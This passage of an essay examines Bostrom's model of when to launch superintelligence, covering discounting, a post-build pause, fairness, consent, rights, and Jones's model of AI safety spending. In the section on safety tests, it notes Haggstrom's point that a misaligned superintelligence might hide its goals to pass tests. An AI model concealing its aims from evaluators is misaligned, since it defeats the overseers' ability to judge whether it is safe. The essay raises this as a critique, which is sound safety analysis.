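Discounting here means counting a good year for less just because it comes later. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as one today. The 1,400 expected years then shrink to the equivalent of 33, and the ordinary 40 years to 18. The highest extinction risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore holds only if people care as much about their 900th year as about next year.

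If life after launch is much better than life now, impatience can have the opposite effect and shorten the delay, because people want the better life soon. This is why the third row of the table has a shorter delay than the first. But even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below 52% in this example. At a higher risk, it would still make sense to wait and improve the odds of reaching that life.

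People may also value additional years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it. Bostrom represents this with a standard utility function, *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where *x* is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of life and γ sets how quickly additional years lose value. At γ = 0, every year counts equally. He uses γ = 0.26, a figure from health economics, which makes a life 35 times as long about 14 times as valuable. An alternative function gives similar delays in most of his scenarios, but can imply much more caution when the possible gain is very large.

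Bostrom concludes that these changes don't overturn his basic result. In the example above, the delay returns to nine years partly because the effects happen to cancel. The curvature estimate also comes from studies of ordinary lifespans. Nobody has observed people choosing between 40 years and 1,400, so applying the same number there is a guess.

### Pausing once the system exists

Safety work may not progress at a steady pace. Before superintelligence is possible, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Once they have the real system, they can examine it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore splits the time before launch into a first phase, when nobody can yet build the system, and a second, when developers have it but choose not to release it. He expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months of the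 second phase, fast progress for about another year, moderate progress for several years, and very slow progress after that.

The threshold rule shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, and safety work at first removes risk at a rate of 70% a year. The threshold is then 2%, so developers should wait. After six months the risk is down to 11%. If progress now drops to 2% a year, the threshold rises to 54%, and under the model developers should launch at once. The 11% risk remains, but reducing it further would now take too long to justify the deaths during the delay.

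In eight scenarios that vary the speed of progress and the time until the system is ready (0 to 20 years), Bostrom finds that the best pause often lasts months or a few years. If the decision-maker can also speed up development, doing so is often best. In one scenario, the system would normally be ready in five years, but the best plan is to speed up development and launch after 1.3 years. Bostrom's summary of the advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means getting the system ready quickly and then taking time before launching it.

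Following only part of that advice is riskier than following all of it. In the model, rushing is worthwhile because a careful pause comes afterwards, but a developer who rushed and then found a rival close behind might have to skip the pause. The model also assumes the burst of safety progress. Researchers plausibly learn most from the real system, but nobody has measured how the risk would fall over time, and the answer depends largely on that.

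Bostrom also considers tests that show how dangerous a system is. In his model, the true risk at the start of the second phase is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The average risk is 40% before the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The best launch date then depends on the test results instead of being fixed in advance. The best policy usually means launching within a year or two if the initial risk is not very high, and waiting longer after repeated failures.

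The tests in this model provide weak but real evidence about whether a system is safe. Haggstrom points out in *Full speed ahead!* that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might understand its situation well enough to hide them. If dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, a pass is no evidence of safety, and developers who trusted it would launch too early.

### Priority for those who are worse off

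People who are old or ill have less time to wait. If the risk starts at 50% with 5% yearly progress, someone with a constant 10% chance of dying each year, and so 10 years left on average, has a threshold of 66%, so launching immediately is best for them. Someone with 60 years left on average has a threshold of 23%, so the best delay for them is about 15 years. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain.

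Many ethicists and economists think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch because it gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor. Poor countries have younger populations, but people there have fewer years left on average than those in rich countries.

How far this argument goes depends on whether the worse off are the old, who have few years left, or the young, who have lived few so far. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived fewer years gives someone priority. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a drug, and there is only one dose. He says the 10-year-old has no stronger claim just for having lived less. He finds total lifespan a more plausible measure, which in rich countries would tend to favour people around 80 over the young,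 because the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

Another view is that a life is more or less complete at about 70. If so, an early launch risks depriving the young of a normal life and offers the old little that they lack, so the best launch date moves considerably later. Bostrom thinks people are drawn to this view because old age today brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but we can learn little from it about how they would weigh their own extra years against a risk to their grandchildren.

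The argument also assumes the worse-off would get the treatments. If a poor person has only a 1% chance of getting 1,400 years, and otherwise keeps the usual 40, a successful launch gives that person an expected 53.6 years. The highest risk that person should accept is then 25%, not 97%. Giving priority to the poor could therefore favour delay, unless somebody guarantees them access.

### What Bostrom does not claim

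Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves the impersonal perspective for future work, along with what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. In an earlier paper, he showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile from the impersonal perspective if they reduced existential risk.

He also points out that nobody can simply choose a launch date. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, move work to secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. If computing power kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterwards. He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends when competitors catch up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and an international ban would need tight enforcement, which risks tyranny.

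In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be one component of a more plausible view.

Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, doesn't accept this defence. He says Bostrom chose to publish this analysis now and leave the other for later, and policymakers may act on the first before the second exists. Several readers made the related complaint that the paper's conclusion presents the surgery comparison as *the* appropriate one, without saying that this holds only for somebody who ignores future people.

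### Whose preferences count?

Haggstrom's main objections to the analysis itself are that it leaves out future generations, measures wellbeing instead of what people want, and never mentions consent. He doubts that ordinary people would answer 95%, 20% or even 1% if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He expects them to think the question is crazy. He has no survey to show this, but the studies by Coleman and colleagues suggest that most people see extinction as bad for reasons beyond their own deaths.

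Bostrom discusses living people's concern for one another. An old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and a young person may want an earlier one for a parent's, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Concern for people not yet born is not offset in this way. Online, he agreed that people also want the world not to end, and said that this belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

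Even a modest concern of this kind changes the result. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the example with a 50% risk and 5% yearly progress, the latest launch they would accept then moves from 9 years to almost 22. The risk at launch falls from 32% to about 16%, and humanity's chance of surviving rises from 68% to 82%.

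Haggstrom thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. Bostrom replied online to a similar criticism that surgery patients make the final decision themselves, but somebody else can still analyse the odds to help them choose. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may act on it, because a surgery patient risks one life, while a launch would risk the lives of 8 billion people, many of whom might refuse.

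### Would earlier generations have gambled us away?

Another critic argued that if previous generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a small chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Under the first formula, any generation with an average of 40 years left should accept a 90% chance of extinction in exchange for a 10% chance of 1,400 years. The first generation offered that gamble would take it, so later generations would probably never exist.

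The historical comparison is not quite fair, because no earlier generation had a technology that might plausibly have given everyone centuries of life at the risk of killing everyone. People who searched for elixirs mostly endangered themselves. But the objection works even if the offer is hypothetical. The person-affecting view would have approved of a gamble that we are very glad nobody took, and people born in the next century could be just as glad if we don't take ours.

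In the discussion, Bostrom replied more generally that governments already spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, and that philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't fully hold. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, since a person can discount future lives heavily and still think it terrible if there are none.

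### Could medicine manage without superintelligence?

The 97% limit is based on the assumption that, without superintelligence, people would go on dying as they do now. If ordinary research, or AI well short of superintelligence, had a 20% chance of giving present people 1,400 years, not launching would give them 312 expected years instead of 40, and the limit would fall to 78%.

Bostrom models this. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of them would live to see it. When he lets the death rate fall to its level after a successful launch, pauses become longer, though not dramatically at a 3% discount rate, and they can become very long at 1.5%. If people do not discount the future and life after launch would be no better, the threshold falls to zero, and there is no reason to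 launch while safety is still improving.

Readers complained that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although he varies the speed of safety progress in detail. He replied, still without an estimate, that research on ageing has been slow so far, that new treatments take years of trials, and that delivering them worldwide would be hard. He thought AI short of superintelligence might help, which he saw as another reason to put any pause as late as possible. The missing estimate matters most for the young, who could wait decades for ordinary medicine to improve.

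The baseline could also get worse, since near-superintelligent systems might help people make biological weapons or set off a war. Bostrom finds that doubling the death rate shortens the best pause only slightly. But he leaves out the possibility that a launch could have results worse than extinction. The online commentary *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* lists this omission among the paper's biggest weaknesses and gives the example of a permanent victory for one's political enemies. If a launch might lead to lives that are as bad as 1,400 good years would be good, each percentage point of that risk counts as much as two points of extinction risk.

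### Why the answer isn't always "wait again"

The threshold rule does not justify waiting for ever, even if waiting another year is worthwhile today. As long as safety improves, the risk keeps falling until it reaches the threshold, and from then on waiting does more harm than good. If progress slows, the threshold rises and the launch comes sooner. Even Binder's patient planner launches eventually, because a humanity that faces a constant hazard and never launches will die out.

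People might still postpone a launch repeatedly if their priorities keep changing. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water but always wants one more minute. The people in charge may also change, and each new group will have its own reasons for delay if its members are healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent repeated postponement, and worries about it more under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. The commentary mentioned above predicts the opposite pressure from elderly Western politicians, who would have extra reasons to hurry.

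### An extra year or two

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies must move quickly enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. Haggstrom read the essay as a case for pressing ahead. By September, both Amodei and Altman wanted slower development, and Amodei has asked for "an extra year or two".

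A delay of that length fits Bostrom's basic model under some assumptions. This example uses an initial risk of 10%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, though that figure also covers permanent disempowerment. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best delay is about a year and a half, and the risk at launch is 3.4%. If safety work removes only 5% of the risk each year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. With today's death rate of 0.8% instead of 2.5%, the year-and-a-half delay doubles to just over three years. The planner who cares only about humanity's survival would wait about six years if the risk halves each year and 32 if it falls by 5% a year.

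The value of an extra year therefore depends on how much researchers can reduce the risk in that time. If they cut it by 5% a year, two years would lower a 10% risk to about 9%, compared with 2.5% if they cut it by half each year. If Bostrom is right that safety work goes fastest once the system exists, the extra time should come between building a superintelligence and releasing it. But he also says the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a company that paused alone for a year or two would lose its lead. A delay of that length would need an agreement between competitors, and probably between the United States and China.

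## Is a certain loss of many better than a chance of losing all?

Bostrom's simplest model sets a 97% limit on the chance of losing everyone, and footnote 21 of his paper extends that limit to a certain loss of 97% of people. A reader replied in 2026 that this footnote undoes much of the argument.

The reader compared two deals, where *R* is the risk that remains when a model recommends launching:

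- All-or-nothing gamble: with probability *R* everyone dies, and otherwise everyone gets a very long life.
- Certain partial loss: a share *R* of people die for sure, and everyone else gets a very long life.

The two deals have the same value in the model. But the reader argued that the partial loss is plainly horrible, and that history has many cases of people killing some so that others could prosper. The gamble must be horrible too, because it is worse than the partial loss for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations. It may leave nobody to have children, while the survivors of a partial loss can repopulate the world.

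The reader also offered to adjust the partial loss to remove other differences between the two options. If equal risks matter, the victims can be chosen at random. If keeping families together matters, whole groups of relatives and friends can be chosen at random instead. The survivors can also have every other benefit that superintelligence would bring.

Bostrom answered that his simplest model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include more factors, such as the falling value of extra years. But they still measure a launch by each person's own prospects, so they lower *R* without distinguishing between the two deals. For example, with a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly safety progress, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32%. The table compares the deals at that level for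 8 billion people, assuming the victims of the partial loss are random.

| | All-or-nothing gamble | Certain partial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 2.56 billion | 2.56 billion |
| Each person's chance of dying | 32% | 32% |
| Each person's expected years after launch | 952 | 952 |
| Fewest possible survivors | None | 5.44 billion |
| Chance that some die while others live | None | 100% |

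Bostrom also gave two reasons for treating the deals differently. First, killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers match. Second, a lottery gives people equal chances but extremely unequal results, which matters to some egalitarians.

### Equal chances and unequal results

We can judge the two deals ex ante, by the prospects people face beforehand, or ex post, by how things turn out. Ex ante, the deals rank equally, because everyone has a 32% chance of dying under either one.

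The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that supports this verdict. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, explains that it combines two requirements. Society should rank risky options by the expected value of social welfare and respect people's own preferences about the risks they face. Together, these imply that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If everyone has the same weight, only the expected total matters. Harsanyi's rule would therefore rank the two deals equally even if we knew in advance who the 2.56 billion victims would be.

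Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected in 1967 that tossing a coin for a prize is fairer than handing it to one person. The philosopher John Broome later added a case in which two people win or lose together.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the prize to Ann | Ann wins | Ann wins |
| Toss for one prize | Ann wins | Bob wins |
| Toss for two prizes | Both win | Neither wins |

Each option gives out one prize on average, so Harsanyi's rule ranks them equally. Many people would rank giving the prize to Ann last and the toss for two prizes first, because the latter gives Ann and Bob the same chances as the toss for one prize and leaves no inequality afterwards. In the AI case, the toss for two prizes corresponds to the all-or-nothing gamble and the toss for one prize to a partial loss with random victims, so ex post equality favours the gamble.

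Fleurbaey doubts that Diamond's coin toss is as valuable as it seems. Suppose a sealed device already contains the winner's name. An impartial judge who could read the name would not care whether it was Ann's or Bob's, so it can't matter that the judge can't read it. A coin toss is much the same, because one person will win, one will lose, and nobody yet knows which. Fleurbaey still sees some value in lotteries. They prevent favouritism, such as giving Ann the prize because she is the niece of the king's butler, and they let both people hope to win until the draw.

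If he is right, choosing the victims at random does little to make the certain partial loss better, because a judge who knows that 2.56 billion people will die already knows the important fact, even without knowing who they will be. A lottery would, however, stop a government from picking its enemies as the victims.

### Measuring the inequality

In later work, Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, turned this approach into a formula. For each possible result, the judge finds the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it. The judge then takes the expected value of those levels. With *n* people at wellbeing levels *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, a standard way to calculate the equal level is

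φ⁻¹((φ(*u*₁) + … + φ(*u*ₙ))/*n*),

where φ is a function that flattens as wellbeing rises, such as the square root.

If the dead have 0 further years, the survivors have 1,400, and φ is the square root, then the partial loss is as good as giving everyone (0.68 × √1,400)² = 647 years. The gamble gives everyone 1,400 years with a probability of 68% and nobody any years otherwise, so its expected level is 952 years. The gamble is therefore much better, although the exact difference depends on φ.

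This calculation separates the two deals, as Bostrom's reply requires, but it does not solve the reader's problem. Without a launch, everyone has 40 years, and a partial loss is still better than that if (1 − *R*)² × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *R* below 83%. A judge with this much concern for equality would approve of killing 6.6 billion people so that the rest could have very long lives.

A much stronger concern for equality avoids that result but has an implication few egalitarians would accept. A judge who looks only at the worst-off person in each outcome would prefer a 99% chance that everyone dies to the certain death of one person. If one death is certain, the worst-off person is sure to get nothing, whereas the gamble has a 1% chance of leaving nobody dead.

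Fleurbaey gives a better argument against the partial loss. He holds that an option is worse if its result would be worse whatever happens. His example is a changing climate that will either help cold regions and harm hot ones or do the reverse. If both results are worse than no change, the change is bad, even if each person is as likely to gain as to lose. Similarly, someone who thinks that a world with 2.56 billion victims and 5.44 billion long-lived survivors is worse than today's must reject the partial loss, because that world is its only possible result. The principle doesn't rule out the gamble, because one of its possible results is a world in which everyone lives for 1,400 years, which could well be better than today's.

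Someone who sets future generations aside can therefore consistently find the partial loss horrible and still accept the gamble. Fleurbaey's approach also gives Bostrom's surgery comparison some support, because he thinks that when everyone is sure to end up equally well off, society should follow people's own expected interests, as if it were one person taking a risk.

But living people are not in that position. Unlike a child, an 80-year-old who dies in a failed launch has already had a long life. The approach also assumes a fixed population, so we can't use it to judge how bad it would be if later generations never existed.

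### Why fairness and fear of catastrophe conflict

Many people would rather accept a certain loss than risk losing everyone at once. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that this attitude, which he called catastrophe aversion, conflicts with a simple idea of fairness. A catastrophe-averse person prefers a more likely disaster with fewer deaths to a less likely one with more deaths, when the expected number of deaths is the same. Fairness, in Keeney's sense, means preferring to spread the same total risk more equally.

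Fleurbaey illustrates the conflict with two people, who face one death on average under every option:

| Option | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob dies and Ann lives | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each has a separate 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Both live or both die | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Let *v*(0), *v*(1) and *v*(2) be the values of no deaths, one death and two deaths.

1. Fairness prefers separate risks to Bob's certain death, so ¼*v*(0) + ½*v*(1) + ¼*v*(2) > *v*(1). This simplifies to *v*(0) + *v*(2) > 2*v*(1).
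2. Catastrophe aversion prefers Bob's certain death to the shared risk, so *v*(1) > ½*v*(0) + ½*v*(2). This simplifies to 2*v*(1) > *v*(0) + *v*(2).

The two inequalities can't both be true, so a planner who uses expected value and counts only deaths must give up either fairness or catastrophe aversion. If the planner keeps fairness, the first inequality also implies that the shared risk is better than Bob's certain death. With 8 billion people, the same preference for sharing risk would lead the planner to choose the all-or-nothing gamble over the partial loss.

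The planner can avoid this conclusion by caring about more than the number of deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes fairness of process from fairness of results. Someone who cares about fair chances could say that random selection has already provided them, and choose the partial loss because it leaves survivors. *Evaluating life or death prospects* (Bovens and Fleurbaey) finds that a judge has more room to respect both kinds of fairness when the only possible results are life and death than in the general case.

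If 8 billion people each faced an independent 32% risk of death, the toll would almost certainly be within 200,000 of 2.56 billion. In a population that large, independent risks are practically the same as the certain partial loss, except that nobody has to choose the victims. The gamble could end humanity because everyone would live or die together. Keeney's proof assumed independent risks, but later researchers extended it to linked ones, the kind posed by a superintelligence that might kill everybody.

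### Is catastrophe aversion reasonable?

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people about Keeney's problem in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982). Respondents chose between the certain death of one unidentified person among *N* and a separate risk of 1/*N* for each person. With 100 people, for example, the separate risks have a 37% chance of killing nobody, a 37% chance of killing one person and a 26% chance of killing more. The results suggested that a majority were averse to catastrophe, but a later review of research on attitudes to social risks found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. A preference for one certain death over a small chance of several also doesn't show what people think about extinction.

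Fleurbaey thinks the preference for a certain loss may rest on an illusion. It seems fairer for *n* people to have a 1/*n* chance of all gaining $10 than for one of them to gain $10 for certain. He argues that the same is true of losing $10, and that dying early is only a larger loss. On this reasoning, a 1/*n* chance that all *n* people die is better than the certain death of one, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

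He allows exceptions. Someone might think that, for losses as large as death, the number of victims matters more than equality among them. Killing the whole population might also prevent far more people from existing than the same number of separate deaths would. In that case, he says, it may be reasonable to prefer one certain death to a 1/*n* chance that all *n* people die. In his later paper, he suggests that catastrophe aversion may be attractive only because people worry about the generations after the disaster.

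That suggestion seems right for extinction. If a disaster killed 5 billion people in one year, it is hard to see why their deaths would be much worse than 5 billion deaths in separate accidents, apart from the effects on survivors and the future. Those effects matter a great deal, but we can count them directly without adding a penalty for people dying together.

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, apply the idea to generations and ask whether a dislike of catastrophe could justify giving less weight to later benefits while still treating generations equally.

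Someone who hates the thought of early extinction might care less about making later generations richer. Suppose humanity has an equal chance of lasting one generation or two, and a planner values history by the square root of its total wellbeing, with each generation contributing 1. A small gain in wellbeing counts for about 0.50 per unit in the short history and 0.35 in the long one. A gain to the first generation is worth 0.43 per unit on average, since that generation exists in both histories. The same gain to the second is worth 0.18, or 41% as much. Survival odds alone would make it worth 50% as much, but the second generation's share is lower because the planner gives extra weight to people in the short history, all of whom belong to the first generation.

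### How much must the future matter?

The reader claimed that even slight concern for future generations makes the gamble worse than the partial loss. This is true if the two are otherwise equal and the survivors of the partial loss are sure to recover. If recovery is uncertain, the partial loss protects the future better only when the survivors are more likely to recover than the gamble is to go well.

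- At a 97% risk, the recovery probability has to exceed 3%.
- At a 32% risk, it has to exceed 68%.
- At a 10% risk, it has to exceed 90%.

These conditions would probably hold in the reader's example, because a superintelligence is helping the survivors. They might not hold after a real partial catastrophe, because the system that killed the victims could still be in control.

If we also care about equality, humanity's future must be worth even more for the partial loss to be the better choice. In the square-root example, the gamble was better by 305 years per person. Even if recovery were certain, the partial loss would be better only if humanity's future were worth at least another 952 good years for each person now alive. That requires much more than slight concern for humanity's future, though 952 years is still less than one 1,400-year life each.

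On the impersonal view, the future could easily be worth more than that. Suppose it holds 800 billion people, 100 times as many as are alive now, and every life counts equally. The gamble's expected loss is then 0.32 × 808 billion, or about 259 billion lives, while the partial loss is 2.56 billion if the survivors recover. That makes the gamble 101 times as bad, and a plausible concern for equality among the living would not outweigh the difference.

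### The same reasoning in reverse

The impersonal view also justifies some terrible trades. Suppose the future is worth 100 times as much as the present population, and survivors are sure to recover. A 1% chance of extinction then has an expected loss of 0.01 × 101 = 1.01 times the value of the present population, while killing 99% of people for certain loses 0.99 times that value. On the impersonal view, it is therefore better to kill 7.92 billion of 8 billion people for certain than to take a gamble that would kill 80 million on average and has a 99% chance of killing nobody.

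The table shows the smallest extinction risk that this view would accept a certain loss of many people to avoid, assuming in every case that the survivors are certain to recover.

| People killed for certain | Limit if the future is worth 100 times the present | Limit if it is worth a million times the present |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (7.92 billion) | 0.98% | About 1 in a million |
| 10% (800 million) | 0.10% | About 1 in 10 million |
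| 1% (80 million) | 0.01% | About 1 in 100 million |

Doubts about recovery overturn the most extreme result, that killing 99% of people is better than a 1% risk of extinction. If the future is worth 100 times the present, the extinction risk becomes the better choice once the survivors have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing to recover. But 7.2 billion survivors would be much more likely to recover than 80 million. Killing 10% of people to avoid a 1% extinction risk would still be better unless the survivors' chance of failing to recover was above about 0.9%.

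A government that believed a rival's AI launch carried a 1% risk of extinction might use the argument to justify a nuclear war. It could easily be wrong about the risk, about whether an attack would remove it and about how many people would survive. These are good reasons not to act on the calculation, but they don't explain why killing 800 million people would be wrong if the figures were correct.

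Adding up the expected remaining years of people alive today can favour killing 97% of them, and adding up future lives can favour killing 99%. Both sums leave out what people are morally permitted to do to one another. Critics of Bostrom therefore can't dismiss his model just because it favours a mass killing.

### Rights and imposed risk

If people have a right not to be killed, nobody may kill 97% of them to lengthen the lives of the rest, or 99% of them to make extinction slightly less likely. The right would be less useful if a large enough benefit always outweighed it. But an absolute right would forbid killing one innocent person even if that were the only way to stop certain extinction, and many people would want an exception there. However, if future lives add up without limit, and a large enough total justifies an exception, a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify one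 too. Someone who wants rights to resist the reverse argument has to limit how far the interests of possible future people can override them.

Rights also bear on Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress to continue. A regulator who decides not to ban a launch arguably allows it. A developer who launches the system does something much more active, and if everyone dies, that action will have killed them.

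The partial loss could also occur without anyone intending to kill. Suppose a company could release a treatment into the air that would certainly kill 32% of people, as a side effect, and let everyone else live for 1,400 years. Releasing it would still be monstrous, even though the company wouldn't choose the victims. So when the same developer would cause the deaths in both deals, the distinction between killing people and allowing them to die explains little of the difference between the deals.

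The remaining difference is that the company knows its treatment will kill people, while the developer in the gamble can hope that nobody will die. That hope is some excuse when the risk is one in a million, but it seems a weak one at 32%.

People also react more strongly to victims they can identify. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people are much more willing to rescue someone in great danger than to prevent a larger number of uncertain deaths. Part of our horror at the partial loss may come from imagining billions of actual victims beside the survivors who profited from their deaths. The gamble's victims are harder to picture because there probably won't be any. So the difference in horror is weak evidence that the gamble is better. But Fleurbaey shows that rescuing people in great danger can also be a sensible way to reduce inequality, so we can't dismiss the whole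 reaction as a bias.

A right against *any* risk of death would forbid driving, flying and most medicine. A right against only certain death would permit the 97% gamble. A workable rule has to fall somewhere between the two, and it would probably consider:

- how large the risk is
- whether the people exposed to it also benefit
- whether they impose similar risks on others
- whether a safer way to get the benefit exists
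- whether they have agreed

If everyone gets the treatments, launching superintelligence at a 10% risk of extinction would raise each person's expected lifespan from 40 years to 1,260. But the risk is large and not mutual. Drivers endanger one another, whereas hardly anyone could expose a developer to a similar danger in return. Whether a safer way exists depends on how much progress safety researchers could make with more time. A 20-year-old can reasonably object that the developer should have waited. An 80-year-old can object to waiting, but that complaint is usually weaker because failing to save someone is normally less serious than killing them.

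### Who could agree to the gamble?

The patient's consent is much of what makes surgery morally acceptable. An operation with a 32% risk of death may be a good choice for someone who wants it, but performing it on someone who has refused is assault. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom said that the outcome will probably come from processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so he thinks the main question may be how different people would want to influence events at the margin. His forecast may be realistic, but it doesn't give a developer permission to impose the risk on people who object.

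Consent gives us a reason to prefer some partial losses, apart from any concern for future generations. A partial loss could in principle affect only volunteers. Suppose a billion people freely entered a lottery with a 32% chance of death and a 68% chance of living for 1,400 years. About 320 million would die, 680 million would have very long lives, and the other 7 billion people would keep the lives they had. Offering this lottery might still be terrible, especially if poverty or illness pushed people into it. But it would kill only people who had agreed to the risk, so it would fit the surgery comparison far better than a launch does.

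The all-or-nothing gamble exposes everyone, whether or not they agree to it. If 70% of people agreed to a 10% risk, 2.4 billion would face it without having agreed, and 240 million of them would die in expectation. Haggstrom's condition of a solid majority is therefore a minimum. We let a majority decide how to spend taxes, but we don't normally let it risk a minority's lives for its own benefit. Children can't give informed consent, and people not yet born can't take part in the decision.

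Requiring everyone to agree would let one person stop the launch. That seems unfair to people who are dying and would gladly take the risk, and they could say that the refusers are condemning them to death. But a person who refuses to risk their own life has not killed those who wanted the gamble, and other medical research can continue. A temporary veto is also easier to defend than a permanent one. If safety research later cut the risk from 10% to one in a million, people who still refused would have a much weaker case.

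National governments could not easily settle the matter for everyone. Bostrom notes that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. If a country of 340 million people launched a system that might kill everyone, 96% of those at risk would be foreigners. A vote there could show that its citizens accepted the risk, but not whether the other 7.66 billion people did.

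### What would people accept?

Readers discussing Bostrom's paper disagreed about how much weight people give to humanity's survival. Some cited falling birth rates, people's tendency to favour the present when saving money, and rising emissions despite decades of climate warnings. Others cited plans to store nuclear waste for centuries, and predicted that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe even if everyone alive had a happy life.

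Falling birth rates are poor evidence of how much people care about future generations, because people can choose not to have children and still expect that others will. Governments' plans for nuclear waste are better evidence, though they require little sacrifice compared with giving up a cure for ageing. Neither shows how much risk of extinction people would accept.

The surveys by Coleman and colleagues bear on this only indirectly. The median American's 30% threshold for making extinction the top priority does not mean that they would accept a 29% risk in exchange for AI's benefits. The question was about priorities among social problems and included no benefit in return for the risk. A survey about consent would have to state what people stood to gain and what would happen if they waited. It should also ask separately about risking their own lives and risking everyone's, because someone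 willing to take the first risk might still refuse to impose the second.

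## How much present income is survival worth?

Few people have had to say what extinction risk they would accept, but everyone accepts small risks of death, and economists use those choices to put a price on safety. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. That $10 million is called the value of a statistical life. It is the money people or governments give up to cut small risks of death, per death avoided, and not the amount anyone would accept in exchange for their life.

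Researchers find these values by asking people directly, or by looking at what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this price to the risk from AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The calculation gives no weight to future generations. The $100,000 protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life, so people could reasonably pay it over many years. Over twenty years, that is about 6% of income a year.

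### A model of safety spending

Jones imagines a dangerous decade, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or stops being a threat. Each year people give up some income for safety work and consume the rest. If *G* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, his formula for the remaining risk amounts to

*δ*₀ × (1 − *φ* + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^*G*).

His baseline values are:

- *δ*₀, the risk of extinction with no spending: 1%
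- *φ*, the share of that risk that money could ever remove: 50%
- *ξ*, the share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove: 50%
- the value of the average American's remaining life: about 180 years of consumption, or $10 million

He also assumes that a year of life counts 1% less for each year people have to wait for it, and that extra consumption matters less as people get richer.

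The table gives his best spending level for several variations. The last column is a recalculation explained below.

| Scenario | Jones's best share of GDP a year | Risk left | Best share if all ten years' costs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 0% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 0% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0% |
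| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 0% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 0% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 2.7% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

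### Do the baseline figures add up?

The March 2025 version of the model seems to contain a mistake. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP removes half of the 0.5 percentage points of risk that can be removed, or 0.25 points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but it costs $85,000. People who care only about their own lives should refuse to spend that much, yet Jones's answer has them spending more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

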